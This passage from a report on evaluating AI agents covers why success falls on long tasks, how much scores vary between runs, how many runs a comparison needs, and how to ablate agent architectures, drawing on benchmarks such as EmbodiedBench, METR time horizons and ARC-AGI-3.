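| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% (99.8%) | 84.5% (98.7%) | 58.5% (97.1%) | 45.4% (97.0%) | 13.1% (94.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.4% (93.3%) | 19.6% (88.2%) | 17.7% (90.8%) | 8.2% (90.7%) | 6.1% (92.7%) |

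A constant success rate of about 98% per action fits Kimi-K2.5's results fairly well, but no constant rate fits those of the Claude models. If Opus 4.6 had kept the per-action success rate from its shortest plans, it would have solved about 98% of the 37-action tasks instead of 22%.

The Claude models' written reasoning suggests why success falls on longer routes. The models propose a route made of two straight lines and a turn, check it for obstacles, and shift it by a row or column if something is in the way. A longer route of this shape is less likely to be clear, so the models more often need a more complicated one. The difficulty then comes from finding that route rather than from a small risk of error repeated at every action.

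Larger grids weren't the main cause of the decline. On grids of the same size, Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 97% on the shortest third of routes to 38% on the longest third. Opus 4.6 did better on the largest grid (80.0%) than on a smaller, more crowded one (48.3%) when both had 120 obstacles.

*LLM-BabyBench* also asked models to predict where a given sequence of actions would leave the agent. For sequences of at least 26 actions, Kimi-K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 77%. Both models did much worse when they had to write plans of that length. The two tests used different levels, but the gap is large. These models seem better at following a long plan than at finding one, so the execution errors that Sinha and colleagues studied are only part of the problem.

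### Basic and long tasks in EmbodiedBench

*EmbodiedBench* compares basic and long tasks in three simulated environments. EB-Habitat and EB-ALFRED are household tasks with high-level commands such as "pick up", while EB-Navigation uses small movements and turns. In EB-ALFRED, the long tasks typically need more than 15 steps. Agents had at most 30 steps for the household tasks and 20 for navigation. The table shows success rates in percent.

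| Model | Habitat, basic | Habitat, long | ALFRED, basic | ALFRED, long | Navigation, basic | Navigation, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 | 58 | 72 | 52 | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 64 | 64 | 54 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 52 | 70 | 58 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 26 | 62 | 58 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 14 | 34 | 0 | 31.7 | 33.3 |

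In the best-known result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on EB-Habitat falls from 96% on basic tasks to 58% on long ones. The compounding model could explain this drop only if the long tasks needed about 13 times as many steps as the basic ones. That is implausible because moving one object already takes about four commands and the limit is 30 steps. But each score comes from only 50 tasks, so the required ratio could be as low as about four. The scores are therefore too imprecise to determine whether the individual steps were also harder.

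On EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38% and GPT-4o 36% on tasks that identify objects by their position relative to others, well below their scores on long tasks. The claim in the benchmark's accompanying analysis that long tasks are the most challenging therefore doesn't hold for every model and environment.

In an analysis of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED, missing steps accounted for 23% of errors and invalid actions for 22%. In another 17%, the model failed to recognise from its history that its plan had gone wrong, and in 13% it stopped too early because it thought it had finished. These errors don't fit the explanation that one bad step ruins a run.

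The ablations of feedback and worked examples used only the basic EB-ALFRED tasks. Without messages about whether an action was valid and why it failed, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. These drops amount to only four or five tasks out of 50, so chance could explain much of them. Removing all ten worked examples had a larger effect, lowering success to around 40%. In a separate test on robot-arm tasks, adding images to two worked examples raised Claude's score by 16.7 points.

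Feedback probably matters more on long tasks, because the agent has more errors to notice and correct, but these ablations didn't test that. One navigation result suggests it does. Without images, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 55.0% to 21.7% on basic tasks and from 55.0% to zero on long tasks.

Later scores on EB-ALFRED show that long tasks don't have to be harder. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68% on basic tasks and 70% on long ones. The paper's own system, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on other tasks from the same household dataset, scored 72% and 80%. When it reasons at each planning step, it lists all the subtasks and the ones already finished, which may help it track its progress. REBP, another trained model in the comparison, scored 54% on basic tasks and 6% on long ones. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

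### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, although the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

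GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model solved most of the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

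METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. How long a task takes a human therefore doesn't capture everything that makes it hard for a model.

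The trend in these measurements is more certain than the individual values. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days over the long run. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

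### Is the failure rate constant?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that METR's results fit a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need. This is the compounding model with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord suggested that success falls as tasks get longer because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether this pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

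If he is right, high reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, those tasks would take just under four hours and about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, so the 99% prediction is hard to check.

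Evidence from METR's data counts against a constant failure rate per minute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas at a constant rate a 30-minute task should carry ten times the risk of a 3-minute one.

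The other finding comes from METR's practice of running each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the failure rate that Ord's formula implies, fewer than 7% would come out the same way all six times, but about two-thirds did.

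The overall curve could still follow Ord's formula if each extra minute of work had the same chance of requiring something the model can't do. Average success would then fall exponentially with length, even though the model would get the same result each time it tried a particular task. Retrying helps only if results vary between attempts. With an independent 50% chance of success each time, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the model can't do a third of the tasks at all, no number of attempts will raise its overall success rate above about 67%.

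### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute in June 2025 raised the same question about what length measures. In Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks. This happened at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

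A solution with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the test caused some of the failures. The models had to write out every move, and some stopped because the answer was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves instead, models did well on a 15-disk puzzle. He also pointed out that some larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, but the scoring still counted models as wrong for not solving them.

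The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but output limits explain only some of the Tower of Hanoi results. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens per answer. If a move takes ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. A 10-disk solution needs only about 10,000, yet models failed there as well. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves also changes the task, since the procedure is well known and a model can write it without tracking the disks.

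Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models knew the plan but made a mistake while carrying it out. They note that the models followed the correct solution for many moves before going wrong. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error with ten disks often came around move 100, roughly what we'd expect from a 99% success rate per move. A model that reliable would almost never complete the 1,023 moves required. But the same model failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so length can't explain all of its failures.

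### Varying only the length

To measure the effect of length, a tester has to add steps without making each one harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the tester can keep ten disks and start the puzzle 50, 100 or 200 moves from the end. This is better than adding disks, which also gives the model more to track. In a household task, the tester could ask the agent to put away one, three or ten similar objects in the same rooms, and give their locations so that searching doesn't get harder.

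The step budget and the output limit should grow with the task. Otherwise, on the longest versions, agents have fewer spare steps to recover from mistakes, as in the example with 30 turns, or cannot fit a full answer within the output limit.

The tester can then trace the extra failures by starting some runs partway through. Suppose an agent often fails at step 80 of its own runs. If it succeeds when started at that step from a correct state with a correct 79-step history, its earlier errors are the likely cause. If it still fails, the tester can give it the same state with no history. Success would then suggest that the length of the history was the problem, while another failure would suggest that step 80 itself is hard.

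## How much scores vary from run to run

An agent can get different scores when it repeats the same test with the same harness and settings. A gap between two agents means little unless it is larger than this variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five software tasks where one setup led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035. A difference of 0.300 on one task in the original run, enough to account for the entire lead, disappeared on repetition.

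### Where the variation comes from

Language models normally choose each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. This is because servers process requests in batches and split the arithmetic across hardware, which changes how numbers are rounded. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't prevent this. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) notes that its model provider gave varying output even with a fixed seed.

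Random layouts, card deals and enemy movements also make scores vary between runs. An opponent that is also a language model adds further randomness, as in MEMO, where win rates varied widely between runs. Timeouts and rate limits can also end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Scores also vary with which tasks happen to be chosen, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure that variation. An agent might score 60% every time on one set of 25 games and 45% every time on another set that looks equally hard.

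### 60,000 coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a 2-point improvement measured with a single run could easily be luck.

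Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores steadier in one harness. The scores of a model called DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both its usual temperature and zero, but its average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at zero. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore only make the agent worse.

The study also shows how a small difference in wording can change the result. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. The change in wording led to a different command, so the model saw different information at the next step.

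Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of their text, but many of these differences are harmless. An ALFWorld agent can open the cabinets in a different order and still find the spray bottle. An early difference matters more if it makes a puzzle unsolvable or leads the agent to a false theory. Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, but they didn't test this.

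### Repeated runs in games and robotics

Game benchmarks usually have far fewer than 500 tasks, so their scores vary more from run to run. If results vary independently from task to task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 7 points on 25 tasks.

The closest equivalent in games is a much smaller experiment in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), which ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on the same 20 ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness the model had written. The table compares these ten runs with other repeated tests, including three runs of each benchmark in *VISTA* and five runs of computer-use tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026).

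| Test | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, 20 games, Sol's own harness | 10 | 48.5 | 4.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 games, VISTA | 3 | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| GameWorld success rate, VISTA | 3 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| AI GameStore, VISTA (median human = 100) | 3 | 136.2 | 14.7 |
| Computer use, 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 90.8 | 1.8 |

Sol's ten scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4. Scores on individual games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.8 points. Averaging over 20 games should reduce that to about 4.2, close to the observed 4.0. Lehmann and Vahdati chose this harness after seeing its results, so it may not be typical.

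VISTA's ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly vary because they are almost at the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's scores were also steady because its result changed between runs on only two of the 50 computer tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none.

Comparable measurements for robots are scarce, and no one seems to have published a study of embodied language-model agents nearly as large as the coding experiment. In AutoLab's household tests, one run of 120 attempts scored about 9 points above the average of the other two.

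### Hard tasks or an inconsistent agent?

An agent can score 50% by always solving the same half of the tasks, or by having an even chance on every task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, distinguish these cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent does much better on some tasks than on others. The variance within a task, σ_w², is large when repeated attempts at the same task give different results. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has an ICC of 1, and the one with an even chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0.

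Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent.

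The published variances suggest that GPT-4o's results were more consistent than GPT-5's, despite GPT-4o's low intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The chance that two attempts at the same question give different results is 2σ_w², where σ_w² is the within-task variance. This is about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed nearly every question, so the questions differed little in difficulty for it. The ICC is therefore easy to misread on its own, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the within-task variance with it.

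The same two variances show how to spend a fixed number of runs. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For a given total nT, using more tasks reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so new tasks help more than repeats for predicting performance on similar tasks. Once a benchmark runs out of tasks, as ARC-AGI-3's public set does at 25 games, only repeats can reduce the variance further. Someone who cares only about those games can ignore the first term.

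### The margin of error on one score

For n independent pass-or-fail runs with success rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 humanoid-robot episodes. If the episodes were independent, the margin would be about 10 points either way, or 51% to 71%. But they came from only ten tasks. The model always succeeded at three of them and, as Artificial Analysis found, always failed at the laundry. Ten episodes of a task that the model always passes or always fails provide little more information about other tasks than one episode would.

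To allow for this, a tester can treat each task's success rate as one observation. The margin is then 2.26 times the standard deviation of the ten rates, divided by √10. For Astra, the margin would be about 22 points if its other 31 successes were spread evenly over the remaining six tasks, and wider if they were not. This method gives the appropriate margin for predicting how the model would do on other tasks of this kind.

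The margin for these ten tasks alone would be at most 8 points if the episodes within each task were independent. They aren't fully independent, because a lucky discovery in the practice phase could improve all ten.

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between scores on related test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for them, and Anthropic reports that on popular tests they can be more than three times as large as unadjusted standard errors.

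Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula also works badly for small samples. For ten successes in ten attempts, it gives a margin of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 72% to 100%.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents have true success rates p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

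n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 80% is called the power of the test.

| True success rates | Independent runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

Many of the comparisons in embodied tests use 50 to 120 runs per agent, which is enough to detect only very large differences.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Both agents attempt the same tasks from the same starting states, and the tester looks only at the pairs where one succeeds and the other fails. If the agents disagree on 20% of pairs, distinguishing a 50% success rate from 55% takes about 630 pairs, compared with 1,560 independent runs per agent. If they disagree on 10%, it takes about 310 pairs. The saving is smaller when the agents are inconsistent, because chance then produces more disagreements. Using the same seed also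 can't keep two runs of a game alike once the agents act differently.

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired successes and failures. If only agent A succeeds in n₁₀ pairs and only agent B in n₀₁, the statistic is

χ² = (|n₁₀ − n₀₁| − 1)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 50, with 15 solved only by A and 5 only by B. McNemar's test, which compares the agents task by task, gives a statistic of (|15 − 5| − 1)²/(15 + 5) = 4.05. This is just above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. An unpaired test of 60% against 50% would not find a significant difference. Its p-value is about 0.15, meaning that equally good agents would show a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.

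For whole-benchmark scores such as RHAE, detecting a difference of δ between two agents takes about 15.7σ²/δ² runs of the benchmark per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores. With Sol's standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about ten runs of each agent. With one run of each, the scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant.

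A few runs of each agent can still produce the wrong ranking. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. They estimated that a comparison based on three runs of each pairing would put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the pairings reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

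### One success in k, or k out of k

An average success rate doesn't show whether retrying helps. Two other measures do: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent made m attempts at a task and succeeded c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks.

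At its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt in one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. It solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every problem had been equally hard for the model, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so it was consistently good at some problems and consistently bad at others. GPT-6 Astra's results on the computer tasks imply a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%, so retrying would help it very little.

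Pass@k is the more useful measure when failures do little harm and there is a way to identify a successful attempt, such as a program that checks puzzle solutions. For a household robot, pass^k is more relevant, because a failed attempt can cause damage that a later success doesn't undo, such as a broken plate.

### Comparing many agents at once

Comparing every pair of six agents takes 15 tests. If all six agents were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 54%. A tester who reported only that pair would be presenting a chance difference as a real one.

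Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every pair, not just the pairs a tester chooses to include.

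### When repetition is worth the money

Sol's harness cost about $8 per game, or $163 for all 20. Running two agents ten times each on all 20 games at that price would cost about $3,300, which seems reasonable for detecting a 5-point difference. ARC Prize publishes one run per setting. It states a cap of $10,000 per run, but all its GPT-6 Astra runs cost more. Ten runs of the cheapest Astra setting would cost about $173,000.

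Repeating those runs would add little to the main finding, since the gap between the two harnesses was at least 36 points. OpenAI's 25-point gain for Sol is also well above the 11-point threshold for single runs, but Banwait's four-point gain from adding a briefing is well below it. These comparisons assume that the other harnesses vary about as much as the one Lehmann and Vahdati tested, which only repeated runs could confirm.

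A tester with a limited budget could run every agent once and repeat only the close comparisons. The tester should fix the number of repeats in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks significant makes false positives more likely.

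## Comparing agent architectures with the model held fixed

Repeated runs can show that one agent really outscores another, but not why. Two agents with the same model may differ in their planner, their memory and their step budget, and any of these could explain the gap. To attribute the gap to the architecture, a tester has to keep everything else the same.

### What has to stay the same

| Keep the same | What goes wrong otherwise |
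|---|---|
| Model | One architecture calls a second, stronger model to write its plans |
| Tasks | One agent gets easier levels or starting positions |
| Information | One agent gets exact coordinates, the other a screenshot |
| Tools | Only one agent can run code |
| Budget | One agent uses ten times as many tokens |
| Tuning effort | The developers spend months on their own design and an afternoon on the baseline |

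Budget is the hardest factor to equalise, because an elaborate architecture usually makes more model calls. A tester can cap each agent's total tokens or cost at the same level and let the simpler agent use what remains for longer reasoning or extra attempts. A single cap may suit one agent better, so it's better to compare them at several.

### One module at a time, or every combination

The usual ablation starts with the full agent and removes one module at a time. The table shows success rates for three invented agents, each with a memory module and a module that checks actions.

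| Agent | Neither | Memory only | Checker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent modules | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Overlapping modules | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Modules that need each other | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Removing modules one at a time can misstate their value. If removing two modules together lowers an agent's score by 30 points but the modules overlap, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so the ablation makes both look useless. If each module works only with the other, removing either one lowers the score by 30 points, and the two losses add up to twice their joint contribution. Adding modules one at a time to a bare agent leads to the opposite mistakes, overcounting modules that overlap and making those that depend on each other look useless.

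A factorial design avoids these mistakes by testing every combination. With two modules, the interaction between them is

I = S(both) − S(memory only) − S(checker only) + S(neither)

where S is the score. It is 0 for the independent modules, −30 for the overlapping ones and +30 for those that need each other.

Testing k modules this way takes 2ᵏ combinations. Five modules need 32, whereas testing the full agent and then removing one module at a time needs only six. The extra runs also help measure each module's average effect, since each module is present in half of all runs. Measuring the interaction I as precisely as a module's average effect takes four times as many runs, because its standard error is twice as large when the four cells of a two-by-two test have equal numbers of runs.

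### Memory and perception in lmgame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested 13 models on six games. Excluding models that can't read images, 60% of runs without the benchmark's modules beat random play. With the modules, 86.7% of runs did. Scores rose significantly in every game except Super Mario Bros.

Six of the models also played Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048 with every combination of memory and perception. The table shows some of their scores, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 0 in Sokoban and 100.4 in 2048.

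| Game and model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| 2048, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

Perception accounts for most of the improvement in Sokoban. In 2048, memory raised three models from far below the level of random play to about that level. In a companion study, *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that models without memory repeat invalid moves. Memory may therefore have fixed this basic fault without making the models good at the game.

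The modules' benefits also overlap. In 2048, adding the perception module raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 29 points without the memory module, but by only 8 with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Sokoban scores suggest that the modules may also depend on each other, though three runs are too few to tell.

This comparison doesn't fully hold the model or the information fixed. OpenAI's o3, one of the two best models in the study, writes the reflections in every agent's memory module. In the grid games, the perception module reads the board directly from the game's code, so the agent gets exact positions it would otherwise have to infer from an image. The gains therefore reflect the combined effect of all the modules, including o3's reflections.

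The benchmark's developers also tried to reduce the effect of prompt wording. For 2048, they started with two prompts written by different graduate students. Five models then each revised a prompt, using the game's rewards as feedback, and the developers kept the version with the highest average score across the models under test. This reduced the variance in scores between starting prompts by 34% to 64%. Choosing by the average avoids tuning the prompt for a single model, although a few models with large gains can still determine which prompt is chosen.

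Memorisation also complicates comparisons of architectures, because an agent that already knows a game's solution has little use for a planner. To test for memorisation, the developers shuffled ten frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros and asked six models to put them in order. The best model got about 31% right, compared with 9% for random guessing. A model's accuracy on this task didn't significantly predict how well it played.

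Memorisation was a greater concern in the courtroom game Ace Attorney, where models that could reproduce more of the script also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.77 across 11 models. The benchmark's developers replaced names, paraphrased the text and required the models to explain their reasoning. They report that the correlation disappeared, but among the six models they retested it only fell from 0.87 to 0.62. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so memorisation could still have played a large part even though 0.62 falls below that threshold.

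### A formal test of planning

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared six prompting strategies and three agent architectures across four language models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten have no solution. The language models read a plain-English description of each task, and a formal model hidden from them checked every action.

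In the offline condition, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online condition, an agent acted through tools and could inspect the state at any time. Each combination was run once on every task, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved, with tokens averaged over the four models.

| Method | Tokens per episode | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
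|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | | | | | |
| Direct answer | 1,500 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought (reason first) | 4,300 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve (list subgoals first) | 2,900 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back (list constraints first) | 3,000 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine (fix formal errors) | 7,100 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
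| Tree of Thoughts (compare partial plans) | 32,300 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| **Online** | | | | | |
| ReAct | 25,600 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion (ReAct plus written lessons) | 28,700 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic (ReAct plus a reviewer) | 45,100 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

The best result was 77.5% offline and 40% online. No gain over direct answers or ReAct was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only 40 tasks, an offline difference had to be at least 25 points to reach significance, so even GPT-4o's 20-point gain from chain of thought was too small.

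Pooling the models strengthens the case for chain of thought. They solved 76 of 160 tasks with it, compared with 56 when answering directly. That difference is significant on an uncorrected McNemar's test even under the least favourable split of wins and losses that the published figures allow. The four models attempted the same tasks, so the results aren't fully independent, but chain of thought probably did help. The results don't support Tree of Thoughts, which used about 22 times as many tokens as direct answers and solved fewer tasks with three of the four models.

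The online results depend heavily on the rule that an impossible action ends the run. Such actions ended about two-thirds of the online runs on solvable tasks. The agents could have avoided many of them by requesting a full description, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. But they inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, even though the prompt advised them to check when unsure.

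This rule also removes much of the architectures' intended benefit. Reflexion normally learns from failed attempts, but here a failed attempt was final, so it could learn only from malformed commands. Critic's reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state. Each proposal it rejected used up part of the budget, and 15% of Critic's runs on solvable tasks timed out, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. ReAct ran without the worked examples it had relied on in earlier tests. All three might do better in a game where mistakes only waste a turn.

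Adding a reviewer or written lessons also did little to help agents recognise impossible tasks. Across all methods, the models identified only 32 of 360, and Critic identified none.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models that don't reason privately before replying, because earlier researchers had designed most of these methods for such models. All four models are now old. Current models already do much of what chain of thought was meant to add, so the results are little help in choosing an architecture for one.

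### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested newer models in a more forgiving environment. Four versions of an agent played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games once per setting:

- **Text** keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- **Program** also maintains a program that simulates the game.
- **Simplification** adds regular prompts to simplify that program.
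- **Verification** also requires the program to reproduce every recorded frame, and comes with templates and checking tools.

All four could write and run code, so the experiment tests the value of maintaining a simulator rather than of the ability to program. The table shows RHAE in percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
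| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Verification came first in all four settings. If the versions were equally good, the chance that one of them would come first in all four is 1 in 64, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is much less certain. In one setting, the verification agent scored 4.8% on a game where it scored at least 47.6% in the other three. A failure like that can lower the average over 25 games by two to four points, which is more than the gap between text and verification with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort.

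The design adds the requirements in order, so it doesn't show what verification would do without simplification. The last step also adds templates and tools along with the requirement to match every frame, and any of these could have helped.

Verification looks less attractive on an equal budget. With GPT-5.5, the verification agent at high effort scored 65.6% and used 205 million price-weighted tokens, while the text agent at xhigh effort scored 72.5% with 68 million. A tester with a fixed budget would have done better to raise the reasoning effort than to add verification. Once effort is at its highest setting, it can't be raised further. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the verification agent scored 98.8% and the text agent 96.0%, but the verification agent used more than three times as many tokens.

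Zeng and colleagues found a much larger effect with their program-writing harness, Schema. Schema tests the model's program against past observations, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan at the first wrong prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% in Schema but 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

They also removed one component at a time and tested the result with Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

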